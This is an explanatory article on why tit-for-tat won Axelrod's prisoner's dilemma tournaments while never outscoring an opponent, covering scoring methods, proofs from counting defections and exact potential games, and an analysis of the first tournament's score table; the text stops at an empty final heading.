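# How tit-for-tat won Axelrod's tournaments without outscoring any opponent

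## What are the game, the tournament and the two ways of keeping score?

Tit-for-tat is a strategy for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players meet many times and each time choose, without knowing the other's choice, whether to cooperate or defect. A player using it cooperates at the first meeting and then copies the other player's previous choice. The strategy became famous through two computer tournaments that Robert Axelrod, a political scientist at the University of Michigan, reported in 1980. It collected the most points in both, although it never outscored its opponent in a match. Economists, biologists, psychologists and political scientists have drawn lessons from that result ever since, but how widely those lessons apply depends on some details of the game and the scoring.

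### The prisoner's dilemma

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher invented the prisoner's dilemma in about 1950, and A. W. Tucker formalised it shortly afterwards. Its name comes from a story about two accomplices whom the police question separately. Each can keep silent, or implicate the other by confessing and hope for a lighter sentence. If both keep silent, the prosecutor can convict them only on a minor charge. If both confess, each confession earns little leniency. Keeping silent counts as cooperating with the accomplice, and confessing counts as defecting.

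Trade policy can have the same structure. In *The Evolution of Cooperation*, Axelrod (1984) gives the example of two industrial countries with barriers against each other's exports. Both would gain if both barriers came down, but each country is better off keeping its own barrier whatever the other does.

In the tournaments Axelrod used the following points, with the first player's listed first:

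| | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **First player cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **First player defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the second player cooperates, the first player earns 3 points by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If the second player defects, the first earns 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defecting earns more points in either case, and the same reasoning applies to the second player. But if both defect, they earn 1 point each, when they could have earned 3 each by cooperating.

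Game theorists label the four payoffs T (the temptation to defect, here 5), R (the reward for mutual cooperation, 3), P (the punishment for mutual defection, 1) and S (the "sucker's payoff" for cooperating alone, 0). Any game with T > R > P > S has the dilemma just described. The usual definition also requires R to exceed the average of T and S, so that two players cannot do better by taking turns exploiting each other. With Axelrod's numbers, taking turns earns each player an average of 2.5 points per round, while steady cooperation earns 3.

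### Why repetition changes the game

A round is one simultaneous choice by the two players, and a match is a series of rounds between the same two players. (Axelrod calls these a "move" and a "game".) In a single round, defection is the only sensible choice for a player who cares only about points. This is still true over repeated rounds if both players know which round will be the last. In the last round there is no later round to influence, so both defect. Since both can foresee this, cooperating in the round before cannot earn anything later either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round, back to the first.

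The argument has no starting point if the players do not know when the match will end. A player's choice in one round can then affect what the other player does in later rounds. Axelrod uses a weight w, between 0 and 1, for how much the next round counts relative to the present one. The weight is below 1 because people tend to value later rewards less and there is always some chance that the two players will not meet again.

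If w is 0.9 and the opponent plays tit-for-tat, a player who always cooperates earns 3 points in every round, for a total of 3 + 3(0.9) + 3(0.9)² + ... = 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30. A player who always defects gets 5 in the first round and 1 in every later one, for a total of 5 + 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 14. Alternating between defection and cooperation earns about 26.3. Defecting still earns more than cooperating in the round itself, but here it loses more than that in later rounds.

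Cooperating is not always right. Against an opponent who always defects, the best reply is to defect in every round. Against grim trigger, which cooperates until the opponent defects once and then defects for ever, the best reply is never to defect, provided that w is above (T − R)/(T − P), which is one half with Axelrod's payoffs. No single strategy is the best reply to both. Axelrod's first formal proposition states that when the future matters enough, no strategy is best independently of what the other player is using. A chess player can safely plan for the opponent's most dangerous move, but a player in the repeated prisoner's dilemma who does the same will expect defection, defect in turn, and bring about the bad outcome.

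Axelrod also excluded from the game most of the ways people escape such situations in practice. Players cannot make binding promises or threats, cannot leave, and cannot find out how the opponent has treated anyone else. They can base their choices only on the record of the match so far.

### Tit-for-tat and the two tournaments

If the best strategy depends on what others play, one way to look for a good one is to collect many strategies and play them against each other. *Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Axelrod, 1980) reports a first attempt. Axelrod invited game theorists to submit computer programs that chose between cooperation and defection based on the match so far. He received fourteen entries, from psychology, economics, political science, mathematics and sociology, and added a fifteenth program, RANDOM, which cooperated or defected with equal probability.

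The tournament was a round robin, so each program played a match against every other, and each also played a copy of itself. A match lasted exactly 200 rounds, and the entrants knew this. Axelrod ran the whole tournament five times to make the results more stable, for a total of 120,000 rounds.

Anatol Rapoport of the University of Toronto submitted tit-for-tat. Its rule has two parts:

1. Cooperate in the first round.
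2. In every later round, do what the opponent did in the round before.

Tit-for-tat was the shortest program entered. Researchers had already tried the strategy with human subjects, and Axelrod had told most of the entrants that it did well in a preliminary tournament. Many of them submitted programs meant to improve on it.

*More Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Axelrod, 1980) describes a second, larger tournament with 62 entries from six countries, plus RANDOM, for a total of 63 programs. Axelrod recruited many of the entrants through journals for users of small computers, and the entrants ranged from a ten-year-old hobbyist to professors of physics and evolutionary biology. All of them had received a detailed analysis of the first tournament. Anyone could submit any program, including someone else's, but only Rapoport submitted tit-for-tat.

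The main change in the format was that entrants no longer knew how long the matches would be. When the length is known, entrants can write programs that defect at the end, when the opponent can no longer respond. Axelrod therefore announced that each round would have a 0.00346 chance of being the last, which corresponds to a w of 0.99654. Before play began, he drew five lengths (63, 77, 151, 156 and 308 rounds, an average of 151) and had every pair of programs play one match of each length.

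The code for the first tournament has been lost, but the programs from the second still exist, and Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) got them running again in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*. In every round, each program received six pieces of information: the opponent's last move, its own last move, the number of the round, a random number, its own running score, and the opponent's running score. An entrant could therefore have written a program that compared the two scores and defected whenever it was behind. Rapoport's program used only the opponent's last move, which it returned as its own. That input was set to "cooperate" before the first round, so the program opened with cooperation.

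Both tournaments ranked the programs by the points they collected over all their matches. Every program played the same number of rounds, so ranking by total or by average gives the same order. Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015), in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, call this an odd way to pick a winner. Football leagues do not rank teams by goals scored, and chess tournaments do not count captured pieces. (This Rapoport is Amnon, not Anatol, and he had co-written one of the entries in the first tournament.) The comparison describes sport fairly, but it does not show that Axelrod's criterion was a mistake. He was looking for a strategy that serves its user well in dealings where both sides can gain. He told entrants to maximise their points over all matches and did not ask them to win any particular one. Rapoport and colleagues' more awkward observation is that most of the programs look as if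 their designers had built them to win individual matches anyway.

### Absolute payoff, relative payoff and match wins

There are two ways to keep score in such a tournament. A player's absolute payoff is the number of points it earns. Its relative payoff is its own points minus those of the player or players it is compared with. A coarser version of relative payoff counts only match wins, meaning matches the player ends with more points than its opponent.

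In a single round, a player's relative payoff against the opponent is 5 for defecting alone, −5 for cooperating alone, and 0 when both make the same choice. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection therefore score the same on this measure, although mutual cooperation gives each player three times as many points.

Scoring by relative payoff also requires payoffs that can be compared between players. Axelrod points out that the payoffs in a prisoner's dilemma need not be comparable. For example, a journalist may receive an inside story, and the official who leaked it may receive favourable coverage. Each can tell whether things are going well, but subtracting one reward from the other would mean little. In a computer tournament, everyone earns the same kind of point, so the subtraction is at least possible.

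A match of five rounds is long enough to show the measures disagreeing. Suppose that one player uses tit-for-tat and consider three ways in which the opponent might play:

| What the opponent does | Opponent's points | Tit-for-tat's points | Opponent's relative payoff | Match win for the opponent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates in all five rounds | 15 | 15 | 0 | No |
| Defects in the last round only | 17 | 12 | +5 | Yes |
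| Defects in all five rounds | 9 | 4 | +5 | Yes |

An opponent who wants match wins, or a high relative payoff, has no reason to prefer the second row to the third, but one who wants points should much prefer the second. It should also prefer the first row to the third, even though it doesn't win in the first.

A player wins a match exactly when its relative payoff in that match is positive, but a win counts as one whatever the margin. If the opponent had defected five times against a player who always cooperates, the score would have been 25 to 0, and this too would count as one match win. Over several matches, a player can win more often than it loses and still have a negative relative payoff. For example, a player who wins two matches by 5 points and loses a third by 25 has a relative payoff of −15.

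Winning a match may reveal little about how many points a program scored. In the first tournament, an entry by the economists Nicolaus Tideman and Paula Chieruzzi averaged 600 points against tit-for-tat's 595 when the two programs met. These scores would result if both programs cooperated for 198 rounds and the Tideman and Chieruzzi program defected in the last two. Cooperating to the end would also have given it 600, so the late defections gained it no points and took 5 from tit-for-tat.

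In the other match, which Axelrod sets out round by round, tit-for-tat played a program entered by Johann Joss, a mathematician from Zurich. Joss's program was a variant of tit-for-tat that defected one time in ten after the opponent had cooperated. Both programs cooperated for five rounds and earned 15 points each. Joss's program defected in round 6, tit-for-tat defected in response in round 7, and the two kept taking turns defecting through round 24. Those 19 rounds added 50 points to the score of Joss's program and 45 to tit-for-tat's. From round 25, when Joss's program made a second unprovoked defection, both programs defected in all 176 remaining rounds, earning 1 point each per round. Joss's program won 241 to 236, the same 5-point margin as the Tideman and Chieruzzi program, but with about two fifths as many points.

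So far the comparison has been between the two opponents in a match, but a tournament table compares each entrant's total with the totals of all the others. The two comparisons can rank the same pair of programs differently. In the first tournament, Tideman and Chieruzzi's entry beat tit-for-tat when they met but finished second to it overall, averaging 500 points per match to tit-for-tat's 504.

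Tit-for-tat came first in both tournaments, first against game theorists who were trying to improve on it and then against entrants who had read why it won. Yet Axelrod writes that it "never once scored better in a game than the other player", and adds that it cannot do so.

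## Why can tit-for-tat never outscore its opponent?

Tit-for-tat answers each of its opponent's defections with one defection in the next round, and otherwise cooperates. By the end of a match it has returned every defection except any made in the last round, which it has no time to answer. It therefore never defects more often than its opponent, so it cannot finish ahead. The difference between their numbers of defections also determines exactly how far behind it finishes.

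### Counting defections

The difference between the two scores changes only when one player defects alone, and then by 5 points. Rounds in which both defect add one to each player's count of defections, so they cancel when one count is subtracted from the other. For any two strategies, then:

opponent's lead = 5 × (opponent's defections − own defections)

In the match described above, Joss's program defected 186 times and tit-for-tat 185 times. That one extra defection accounts for the final margin of 5 points.

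Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move, so it defects as many times as the opponent did in all rounds but the last. The two players' defection counts therefore differ only if the opponent defects in the last round. In that case tit-for-tat loses by exactly 5 points, and otherwise the match is a tie.

The same is true if the match stops early, as a short example shows (C stands for cooperation and D for defection):

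| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent's move | D | C | D | D | C | D |
| Tit-for-tat's move | C | D | C | D | D | C |
| Opponent's lead after the round | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

The opponent defects while tit-for-tat cooperates in rounds 1, 3 and 6, but its lead never exceeds 5 points. Before it can do this again, it must cooperate in a round when tit-for-tat defects, which gives tit-for-tat 5 points and erases the lead.

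The argument holds however the opponent chooses its moves. An opponent that knows tit-for-tat's rule and the length of the match can secure a 5-point lead by defecting at the end, but it cannot get a larger one. The payoffs affect only the size of the margin, which is T − S, the temptation minus the sucker's payoff. Tit-for-tat's opening move matters more, because cooperating first rules out a win. If it defected first and then copied the opponent, the extra defection at the start would make it either tie or win by 5 points.

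The result changes slightly if later rounds count for less, as with the weight w introduced earlier. A defection then counts for a little more than the reply to it one round later. With w at 0.9, a player who always defects earns 14 points and tit-for-tat earns 9. A player who alternates between defection and cooperation, starting with defection, earns about 26.3 points and tit-for-tat earns about 23.7. The opponent's lead can be anywhere between 0 and 5 points, but tit-for-tat still never gets ahead.

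### The margins in the first tournament

The proof can be checked against the score table of Axelrod's first tournament, which Rapoport and colleagues reprint. Tit-for-tat played fourteen programs besides its own copy. It tied with seven and finished exactly 5 points behind five others. The entry labelled NA beat it 362 to 359, and RANDOM beat it 442 to 441.

A single match can only end with a margin of 0 or 5, but Axelrod ran the tournament five times, and averaging over five matches would explain the margins of 3 and 1. If the opponent's last move was a defection in three of the five matches, its average lead is 15/5, or 3 points. RANDOM's lead of 1 point means that its last move was a defection in only one of the five. A program that chooses at random defects on at most one of five last moves about 19 percent of the time, so that result is not unusual.

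The average margin over five matches must be a whole number from 0 to 5, and every margin in the table fits this rule. The fourteen opponents together outscored tit-for-tat by only 29 points.

Some of the ties included defections. The programs by Graaskamp and Downing each tied with tit-for-tat at 597 points, whereas unbroken cooperation would have given both sides 600. Since tit-for-tat never defects first, these programs must have done so in at least some of their matches. The scores were still equal because the programs cooperated on their last move.

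### What mistakes do to the proof

The count assumes that tit-for-tat always copies the opponent's move correctly. This is no longer true when there is noise, meaning a small chance that a player carries out or perceives a move wrongly. *Extortion under Uncertainty* (Hao, Rong and Zhou, 2014) distinguishes between implementation errors, where a player makes an unintended move, and perception errors, where a player misreads the other's move. Either kind can make tit-for-tat defect after the opponent cooperated, or cooperate after the opponent defected.

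Each time tit-for-tat defects unprovoked, it gains 5 points relative to the opponent, and each time it fails to return a defection, it loses 5. Only the tit-for-tat player's own errors have this effect. If the opponent defects by accident, tit-for-tat returns the defection like any other and still can't outscore the opponent.

A single mistake can make tit-for-tat win a match. Suppose it plays 200 rounds against an opponent who always cooperates, and it defects by mistake in round 10. It earns 5 points in that round and the opponent earns none. Both cooperate in every other round, so tit-for-tat wins 602 to 597.

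Against a second tit-for-tat player, the same slip starts alternating defections that last until the end of the game. The second player retaliates in round 11, the first retaliates in round 12, and so on. After 200 rounds, the player who slipped wins 507 to 502, but both would have earned 600 without the slip.

If tit-for-tat sometimes cooperates by mistake, there is no limit to how far it can fall behind. Against an opponent who always defects, tit-for-tat without errors falls 5 points behind in the first round and no further after that. If it mistakenly cooperates in one round out of a hundred, it can expect to be about 15 points behind after 200 rounds, and the gap keeps growing in longer matches. *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity* (2020) restricts its claim that tit-for-tat both encourages cooperation and never falls behind to the ideal case where players make no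 implementation errors. The programs in Axelrod's two tournaments always made the moves they chose, so the proof covers every match.

### In which other games does this hold?

The prisoner's dilemma has two actions, but tit-for-tat can be played in any game where both players choose from the same list. In *When is tit-for-tat unbeatable?*, Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper (2013) work out in which of these games it is safe from being outscored. They consider symmetric two-player games, where a player's payoff depends only on the two actions chosen. They let tit-for-tat start with any action, because many games have no action that could be called cooperation. The opponent may be perfectly patient and know in advance everything the tit-for-tat player will do, including the opening move.

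For each game, they define a relative payoff game with the same players and actions, in which each player's payoff is its own points minus its opponent's. One player's lead is always the other's deficit, so the relative payoff game is zero-sum even when the original game is not.

An opponent who knows tit-for-tat's opening move can choose the best reply to it, and so may gain a lead in the first round. Duersch and colleagues allow for this by calling tit-for-tat "essentially unbeatable" if the opponent's total lead, after any number of rounds, can never exceed the largest lead possible in a single round. In the prisoner's dilemma with Axelrod's payoffs, that limit is 5 points.

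According to their theorem, tit-for-tat has this property in every exact potential game and in no other symmetric two-player game. In an exact potential game, each combination of actions can be assigned a number, called the potential, so that whenever one player alone switches actions, that player's payoff changes by exactly as much as the potential does. The same potential applies to both players.

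The prisoner's dilemma qualifies. Let the potential be 0 if both cooperate, 2 if one defects and 3 if both defect. Switching to defection against a cooperator raises a player's payoff from 3 to 5 and the potential from 0 to 2. Against a defector, the same switch raises the payoff from 0 to 1 and the potential from 2 to 3. Each payoff can then be split into the potential, which both players share, and a remainder that depends only on what the other player did:

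| Own move, other's move | Payoff | Potential | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| C, C | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| C, D | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| D, C | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| D, D | 1 | 3 | −2 |

Subtracting one player's payoff from the other's cancels the potential and leaves only the remainders. Each action can therefore be given a fixed rating, so that a player's lead in any round is the rating of their action minus the rating of their opponent's. Here, defection has a rating of 5 and cooperation a rating of 0. A symmetric two-player game has such ratings if and only if it has an exact potential.

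One half of the theorem follows quickly from this. Write f for the rating, x₁, x₂, ..., xₙ for the opponent's actions and y₁ for tit-for-tat's opening action. From the second round on, tit-for-tat's action is the opponent's previous one, so the opponent's total lead is

[f(x₁) − f(y₁)] + [f(x₂) − f(x₁)] + ... + [f(xₙ) − f(xₙ₋₁)] = f(xₙ) − f(y₁).

All the terms cancel except those for the opponent's last action, xₙ, and tit-for-tat's first, y₁. The opponent's final lead is therefore the lead it would get by playing xₙ against y₁ in one round, which can't exceed the largest lead possible in one round. If tit-for-tat opens with cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, this lead is 5 or 0, which matches the result from counting defections.

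For the other half, Duersch and colleagues consider an opponent that cycles through three actions, a, b and c, with tit-for-tat always one step behind. If a full cycle gave the opponent a net gain, it could repeat the cycle and build up a lead without limit. If the cycle gave it a net loss, it could reverse the cycle and turn the loss into a gain, because the relative payoff game is zero-sum. So if tit-for-tat is essentially unbeatable, every cycle of three actions must net exactly zero. The lead a gets over b therefore equals the lead a gets over c plus the lead c gets over b. Any action can then serve as the reference point, with every other action rated by its lead over it. These ratings give the game an exact potential.

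Chicken is a game that passes this test. Two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. In the version that Duersch and colleagues use, each gets 3 if both swerve and 0 if neither does. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 4. An opponent can take a lead of 3 by going straight while tit-for-tat swerves. Before it can do so again, it has to swerve once while tit-for-tat goes straight, which erases the lead. Its lead therefore never exceeds 3. The opponent's lead is limited in the same way in every symmetric game with two actions, because a profitable circuit needs at least three.

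In rock-paper-scissors, an opponent can beat tit-for-tat by a margin that keeps growing. Tit-for-tat always repeats the opponent's last move, so the opponent can win every round from the second on by playing whatever beats its own last move (paper after rock, scissors after paper, rock after scissors). If a win is worth 1 point and a loss −1, the opponent's lead grows by 2 points per round.

The opponent can exploit tit-for-tat like this without winning every round. In another example from Duersch and colleagues, the opponent cycles through three actions, scoring 1 point less than tit-for-tat, then 10 more, then 1 less. This adds 8 points to its lead every three rounds. A player who copied the opponent only after the opponent had scored more would be safe in this game, because it would never leave the strongest action once it had reached it. Tit-for-tat copies the opponent regardless of who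 scored more, so the opponent can lead it back to a weaker action.

Many games that economists study have an exact potential. For example, suppose two firms choose how much to produce, and the market price falls in a straight line as their combined output rises. The only part of a firm's profit that depends on both quantities is a term that multiplies them together. This term is the same for both firms, so it cancels when their profits are compared. In a public goods game, both players get the same benefit from their joint contributions, so their payoffs differ only by the cost of their own contributions. A player who copies the other's last contribution can fall behind by at most one round's difference in payoff. Duersch and colleagues prove all this for two players and leave larger groups to future research.

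### Equal averages

A lead that can never exceed a fixed number of points becomes negligible per round if the match is long enough. In a 200-round match, a 5-point lead is 0.025 points per round, and in an infinitely long match the difference in averages disappears. Ueda (2021), in *Unbeatable Tit-for-Tat as a Zero-Determinant Strategy*, proves that when any symmetric two-player game with an exact potential is repeated infinitely and all rounds count equally, tit-for-tat makes the two players' expected average payoffs equal, whatever the opponent does.

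A zero-determinant strategy lets a player single-handedly force a linear relation, such as equality, between the two players' average payoffs. William Press and Freeman Dyson described these strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma in 2012. Ueda shows that tit-for-tat is a zero-determinant strategy in exactly the games that have an exact potential. Duersch and colleagues had already shown that it is essentially unbeatable in exactly those games, so in any given game tit-for-tat has either both properties or neither.

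His proof compares tit-for-tat with a player who repeats its own last action. Shifting a player's list of actions by one round changes only the ends of the list, so over a long match the frequency of each action stays the same. Tit-for-tat always copies the opponent's last action, so in the long run it plays each action as often as the opponent does. If each action has a fixed rating, the two players have equal average ratings and therefore equal payoffs.

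Ueda illustrates the condition with two zero-sum games that differ only in the payoffs for one pair of actions. Each game has three actions, and the opponent cycles through actions 1, 3 and 2. In the game with an exact potential, the opponent gains 1 point in each of two rounds and loses 2 in the third, so both players average zero. In the other game, both players score 0 in the third round, so the opponent averages 2/3 of a point per round and tit-for-tat averages −2/3.

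Earlier work had shown that tit-for-tat cannot fall behind by more than a fixed amount. Showing that the two players' average scores are equal is a stronger result because it also rules out getting ahead, and Ueda notes that tit-for-tat "can also never win". Tit-for-tat makes the two averages equal, but how high they are depends on what the opponent does. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players average 3 points if the opponent always cooperates and 1 point if it always defects.

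Errors also undo the equality. Mamiya and Ichinose (2019), in *Strategies that enforce linear payoff relationships under observation errors*, study players who decide based only on the last round and sometimes misread the opponent's move. They find that zero-determinant strategies can still force linear relations, and that the only other strategies that can do so are those that ignore the opponent. But no player of this type can guarantee equal payoffs. To avoid getting ahead of an opponent who always cooperates, the player would have to keep cooperating even when it seems to see a defection. It would then also keep cooperating with an opponent who really does defect every time, and would fall behind in every round. Hao and colleagues find that, under noise, a player who uses a zero-determinant strategy to stay ahead can still make its own payoff rise faster than the opponent's, but can no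 longer be sure of having the higher one.

All these results concern a player who copies its opponent and compares its score with that opponent's. Ueda (2025), in *Unbeatable imitation of a friend*, considers two separate matches of the same game, in which a player in one match copies the player in the same role in the other. In his example, Alice and Bob work for the same firm. Alice decides how much apple juice to produce and Bob how much orange juice, and each faces a competitor in a similar market. Alice copies Bob's decisions to save work, but does not want to do worse than he does.

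Copying protects Alice only if her payoff depends solely on her own action. In the prisoner's dilemma, it also depends heavily on her opponent's. Suppose Alice and Bob play separate matches and both cooperate in every round. If Alice's opponent always defects and Bob's always cooperates, she earns 0 points per round and he earns 3, so her deficit grows for as long as the matches last.

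## How can a strategy that wins no match finish first?

A strategy's tournament score is the sum of its points from many matches. An opponent can outscore tit-for-tat by 5 points in their match but lose hundreds in its matches with everyone else, and so finish far below tit-for-tat.

### What a point is worth in a round robin

Suppose N programs enter a round robin. If one program earns an extra point, its lead over each of its N − 1 rivals grows by one point. If it instead lowers one opponent's score by a point, its lead grows over that opponent only. Lowering an opponent's score by a point therefore increases the program's average lead over its rivals by 1/(N − 1) as much as earning a point does.

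An entrant that wants the largest possible average lead should try to maximise, in each match,

own points − (opponent's points)/(N − 1).

With two entrants, this is simply the relative payoff. In a field of 15, the size of Axelrod's first tournament, each of the opponent's points counts for one fourteenth. In a field of 63, the size of the second, it counts for one sixty-second. The larger the field, the closer the formula comes to the absolute payoff. (The same fraction matters when strategies compete in small populations.)

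Consider a 200-round match against tit-for-tat. A player who always cooperates earns 600 points, and so does tit-for-tat. A player who always defects earns 204 and leaves tit-for-tat with 199. The formula gives these two ways of playing the following values:

| Number of entrants | Always cooperating | Always defecting |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 5 |
| 3 | 300 | 104.5 |
| 15 | 557 | 190 |
| 63 | 590 | 201 |

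Defecting is better only if the two players are alone. A third entrant is enough to make cooperation worth almost three times as much.

However, an entrant can lead the others on average and still not finish first. It must outscore its closest rival, and a point taken from that rival counts in full toward that lead. But an opponent gains little by targeting tit-for-tat, because it can't get more than 5 points ahead in a match. An opponent that defects for 200 rounds instead of cooperating lowers tit-for-tat's score by 401 points and its own by 396, which helps every other entrant against both of them.

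### A worked tournament

A very small tournament shows how much the other entrants matter. Matches last 200 rounds, and no program plays its own copy.

If always defect and tit-for-tat are the only entrants, always defect wins their match 204 to 199 and finishes first. If grim trigger also enters, always defect beats it by the same score, but tit-for-tat and grim trigger cooperate with each other throughout and earn 600 points each. Always defect then finishes last with 408 points despite winning both its matches, while the other two have 799 each without winning any.

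The order changes again if a program that always cooperates joins:

| | Points from always defect | Points from tit-for-tat | Points from grim trigger | Points from always cooperate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Always defect** | – | 204 | 204 | 1,000 | 1,408 |
| **Tit-for-tat** | 199 | – | 600 | 600 | 1,399 |
| **Grim trigger** | 199 | 600 | – | 600 | 1,399 |
| **Always cooperate** | 0 | 600 | 600 | – | 1,200 |

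Always defect is back in first place, 9 points ahead. Tit-for-tat earned as much from the new entrant as it could without defecting first, but always defect earned 400 points more from that entrant. A fifth entrant that retaliates, such as a second copy of tit-for-tat, would put tit-for-tat ahead of always defect again. Always defect would then have 1,612 points, while grim trigger and both copies of tit-for-tat would each have 1,999.

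The same calculation works for larger fields with one always-defect program, some programs that retaliate like tit-for-tat or grim trigger, and some that always cooperate. Always defect scores well only against the unconditional cooperators. If there are fewer than about a hundred of them, it comes first exactly when the retaliators outnumber them by no more than one.

Axelrod's programs also played their own copies, which favours strategies that cooperate with themselves. In the four-entrant tournament above, playing a copy of itself would add 600 points to tit-for-tat's total and 200 to always defect's. Tit-for-tat and grim trigger would then tie for first with 1,999 points each, while always defect would have 1,608.

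The other feature is the choice of payoffs. Rapoport and colleagues conjecture that tit-for-tat might not have won Axelrod's tournament with a temptation of 200, a reward of 1, a punishment of −1 and a sucker's payoff of −200. These payoffs still make a prisoner's dilemma, but in the three-entrant tournament they make always defect the winner. It earns 200 points in the first round of each match and loses 199 over the rest, for a total of 2 across its two matches. Tit-for-tat loses 399 points against always defect and earns 200 with grim trigger, for a total of −199. With these payoffs, it takes four retaliating programs, instead of two, to keep always defect from finishing first.

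### Where tit-for-tat's lead came from

The first tournament had a much more varied field. The table below summarises Axelrod's list of every program's average score against every other. A program "won" against another if its average score in their matches was higher. Only the average points column includes each program's match against its own copy.

| Program | Average points | Won | Drawn | Lost | Average margin |
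|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 504 | 0 | 7 | 7 | −2 |
| Tideman and Chieruzzi | 500 | 11 | 1 | 2 | +50 |
| Nydegger | 486 | 1 | 5 | 8 | −30 |
| Grofman | 482 | 5 | 5 | 4 | +26 |
| Shubik | 481 | 3 | 6 | 5 | +32 |
| Stein and Rapoport | 478 | 10 | 1 | 3 | +58 |
| Friedman | 473 | 5 | 7 | 2 | +62 |
| Davis | 472 | 4 | 5 | 5 | +50 |
| Graaskamp | 401 | 4 | 2 | 8 | +50 |
| Downing | 391 | 6 | 1 | 7 | +52 |
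| Feld | 328 | 12 | 2 | 0 | +43 |
| Joss | 304 | 12 | 2 | 0 | +18 |
| Tullock | 301 | 6 | 0 | 8 | +9 |
| Name withheld | 282 | 3 | 0 | 11 | −152 |
| RANDOM | 276 | 1 | 0 | 13 | −265 |

Tit-for-tat trailed its fourteen opponents by a total of 29 points, out of a possible 70. The runner-up, by Tideman and Chieruzzi, outscored its opponents by 703 points but finished 61 points behind tit-for-tat over the fifteen matches.

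Against nine of the fifteen programs, the two leaders had almost the same score. The gap between them came from the other six:

| Opponent | Tit-for-tat's points | Runner-up's points | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graaskamp | 597 | 310 | +287 |
| Joss | 225 | 213 | +12 |
| Feld | 280 | 271 | +9 |
| Tullock | 279 | 291 | −12 |
| Name withheld | 359 | 455 | −96 |
| RANDOM | 441 | 573 | −132 |
| The other nine together | 5,387 | 5,394 | −7 |

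The runner-up scored much higher than tit-for-tat against the two lowest-ranked programs. One of them, RANDOM, ignores its opponent's moves, so the best reply is to defect in every round, which earns about 600 points. Tit-for-tat cooperates whenever RANDOM has just cooperated, and it earned only 441 points, less than any other program earned against RANDOM.

The runner-up gained 5 points on tit-for-tat when the two met, but lost 287 to it in their matches against Graaskamp's program. The runner-up beat that program 310 to 305, while tit-for-tat drew with it at 597 points each. The runner-up had the better result by match wins, but the tournament ranked programs by total points.

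Axelrod calls a program "nice" if it is never the first to defect, though for this tournament he overlooks defections in the last few rounds. The eight nice programs took the first eight places. Each earned about 600 points in eight of its fifteen matches, seven against the other nice programs and one against its own copy. The best program that was not nice averaged 401 points per match.

The nice programs scored almost the same with each other, so their order depended on how they did against the rest. Axelrod found that two programs largely determined the order at the top without doing well themselves, and he calls them "kingmakers." One was Graaskamp's. The other, by Leslie Downing, estimated how often its opponent cooperated after it cooperated and how often after it defected, then chose the moves that should earn the most in the long run. If the two estimates were similar, it treated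 the opponent as unresponsive and defected.

Downing's program started with the assumption that opponents did not respond to its moves, so it defected in the first two rounds. The reactions of tit-for-tat and the runner-up raised its estimate of the payoff from cooperating, and they earned 597 and 601 points against it. It never settled into steady cooperation with the other six nice programs, which earned between 158 and 309.

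Tit-for-tat was the only nice program to do well with both kingmakers. None of the other seven nice programs earned more than 433 points against Graaskamp's program. Removing both kingmakers from the score table drops tit-for-tat from first place to eighth, with an average of 490 points per match. The other seven then average between 503 and 515.

Tit-for-tat did well with Downing's program partly because it answers every defection at once and then returns to cooperation, which makes it easy for such a program to learn from. But the scores show no general advantage over the other nice programs in this field, only a large advantage in two matches and a moderate disadvantage in several others.

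### Ranking the programs by match wins

Feld's and Joss's programs never lost a match, but they finished eleventh and twelfth in the tournament. Each won twelve of its fourteen matches against other programs and drew two, including the one they played against each other. If the programs were ranked by wins, tit-for-tat would be last, with none. If a draw counted as half a win, as in chess, it would still only tie for twelfth.

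Rapoport and colleagues compared the two rankings for the whole field and found a rank correlation of −0.10. The scale runs from 1 (the same order) to −1 (the reverse order), with 0 meaning no overall tendency either way. In football, by contrast, teams that score many goals also tend to finish high in the league.

That number needs a small correction. Their table ranks Joss's program first with ten wins and Feld's joint third with twelve. The ranks follow from the scores they reprint, but two of those scores differ from Axelrod's enough to change the result of a match. They give Grofman's program 289 points against Feld's instead of 280, and Feld's program 271 points against the runner-up instead of 272. Axelrod's scores, which agree with the averages he printed, give Feld's and Joss's programs twelve wins each and a correlation of −0.17. With only fifteen programs, neither correlation is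 clearly different from zero.

Even with a correlation near zero, winning a match could lower a program's score by a lot or hardly at all, and a count of match wins doesn't show the difference. Stein and Rapoport's program won ten matches and still finished sixth, and the runner-up won eleven. They beat most of the other nice programs 600 to 595, apparently by defecting in the last two rounds, which didn't lower their own scores. Joss's program also outscored tit-for-tat by 5 points, but its defections came early enough to start long series of retaliation. It averaged only 230 points in those matches, less than half of the 600 available from steady cooperation.

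Counting wins ignores their size, so one could also rank the programs by their average margin. In *Nice Guys Finish Last—Sometimes*, Behr (1981) analysed Axelrod's results in terms of both winning consistently and winning by the largest average margin. He concluded that the approach that had earned the most points was not necessarily good for outscoring opponents.

The score table supports him. By average margin over opponents, tit-for-tat comes twelfth and Friedman's program, grim trigger, comes first, at 62 points per match. Grim trigger outscored its opponents by 866 points in total, but 846 of those came from its matches with the two lowest-placed programs, RANDOM and the anonymous entry. Against most of the others, it drew or won by a few points. A high average margin in this tournament therefore mainly reflected severity towards those two programs, and was a poor measure of how a program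 fared against stronger ones.

Rapoport and colleagues also looked at a 2004 tournament of 223 programs, which used the same payoffs but added noise. Programs that won more matches tended to earn fewer total points, with a correlation of −0.45. A correlation this strong would be very unlikely to arise by chance among 223 independent programs, but many competitors entered several programs, so there were fewer independent designs. The result is still good evidence that match wins are a poor guide to points, but it is weaker evidence about how strong the negative relation would be among other sets of programs.

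### Other formats and other entrants

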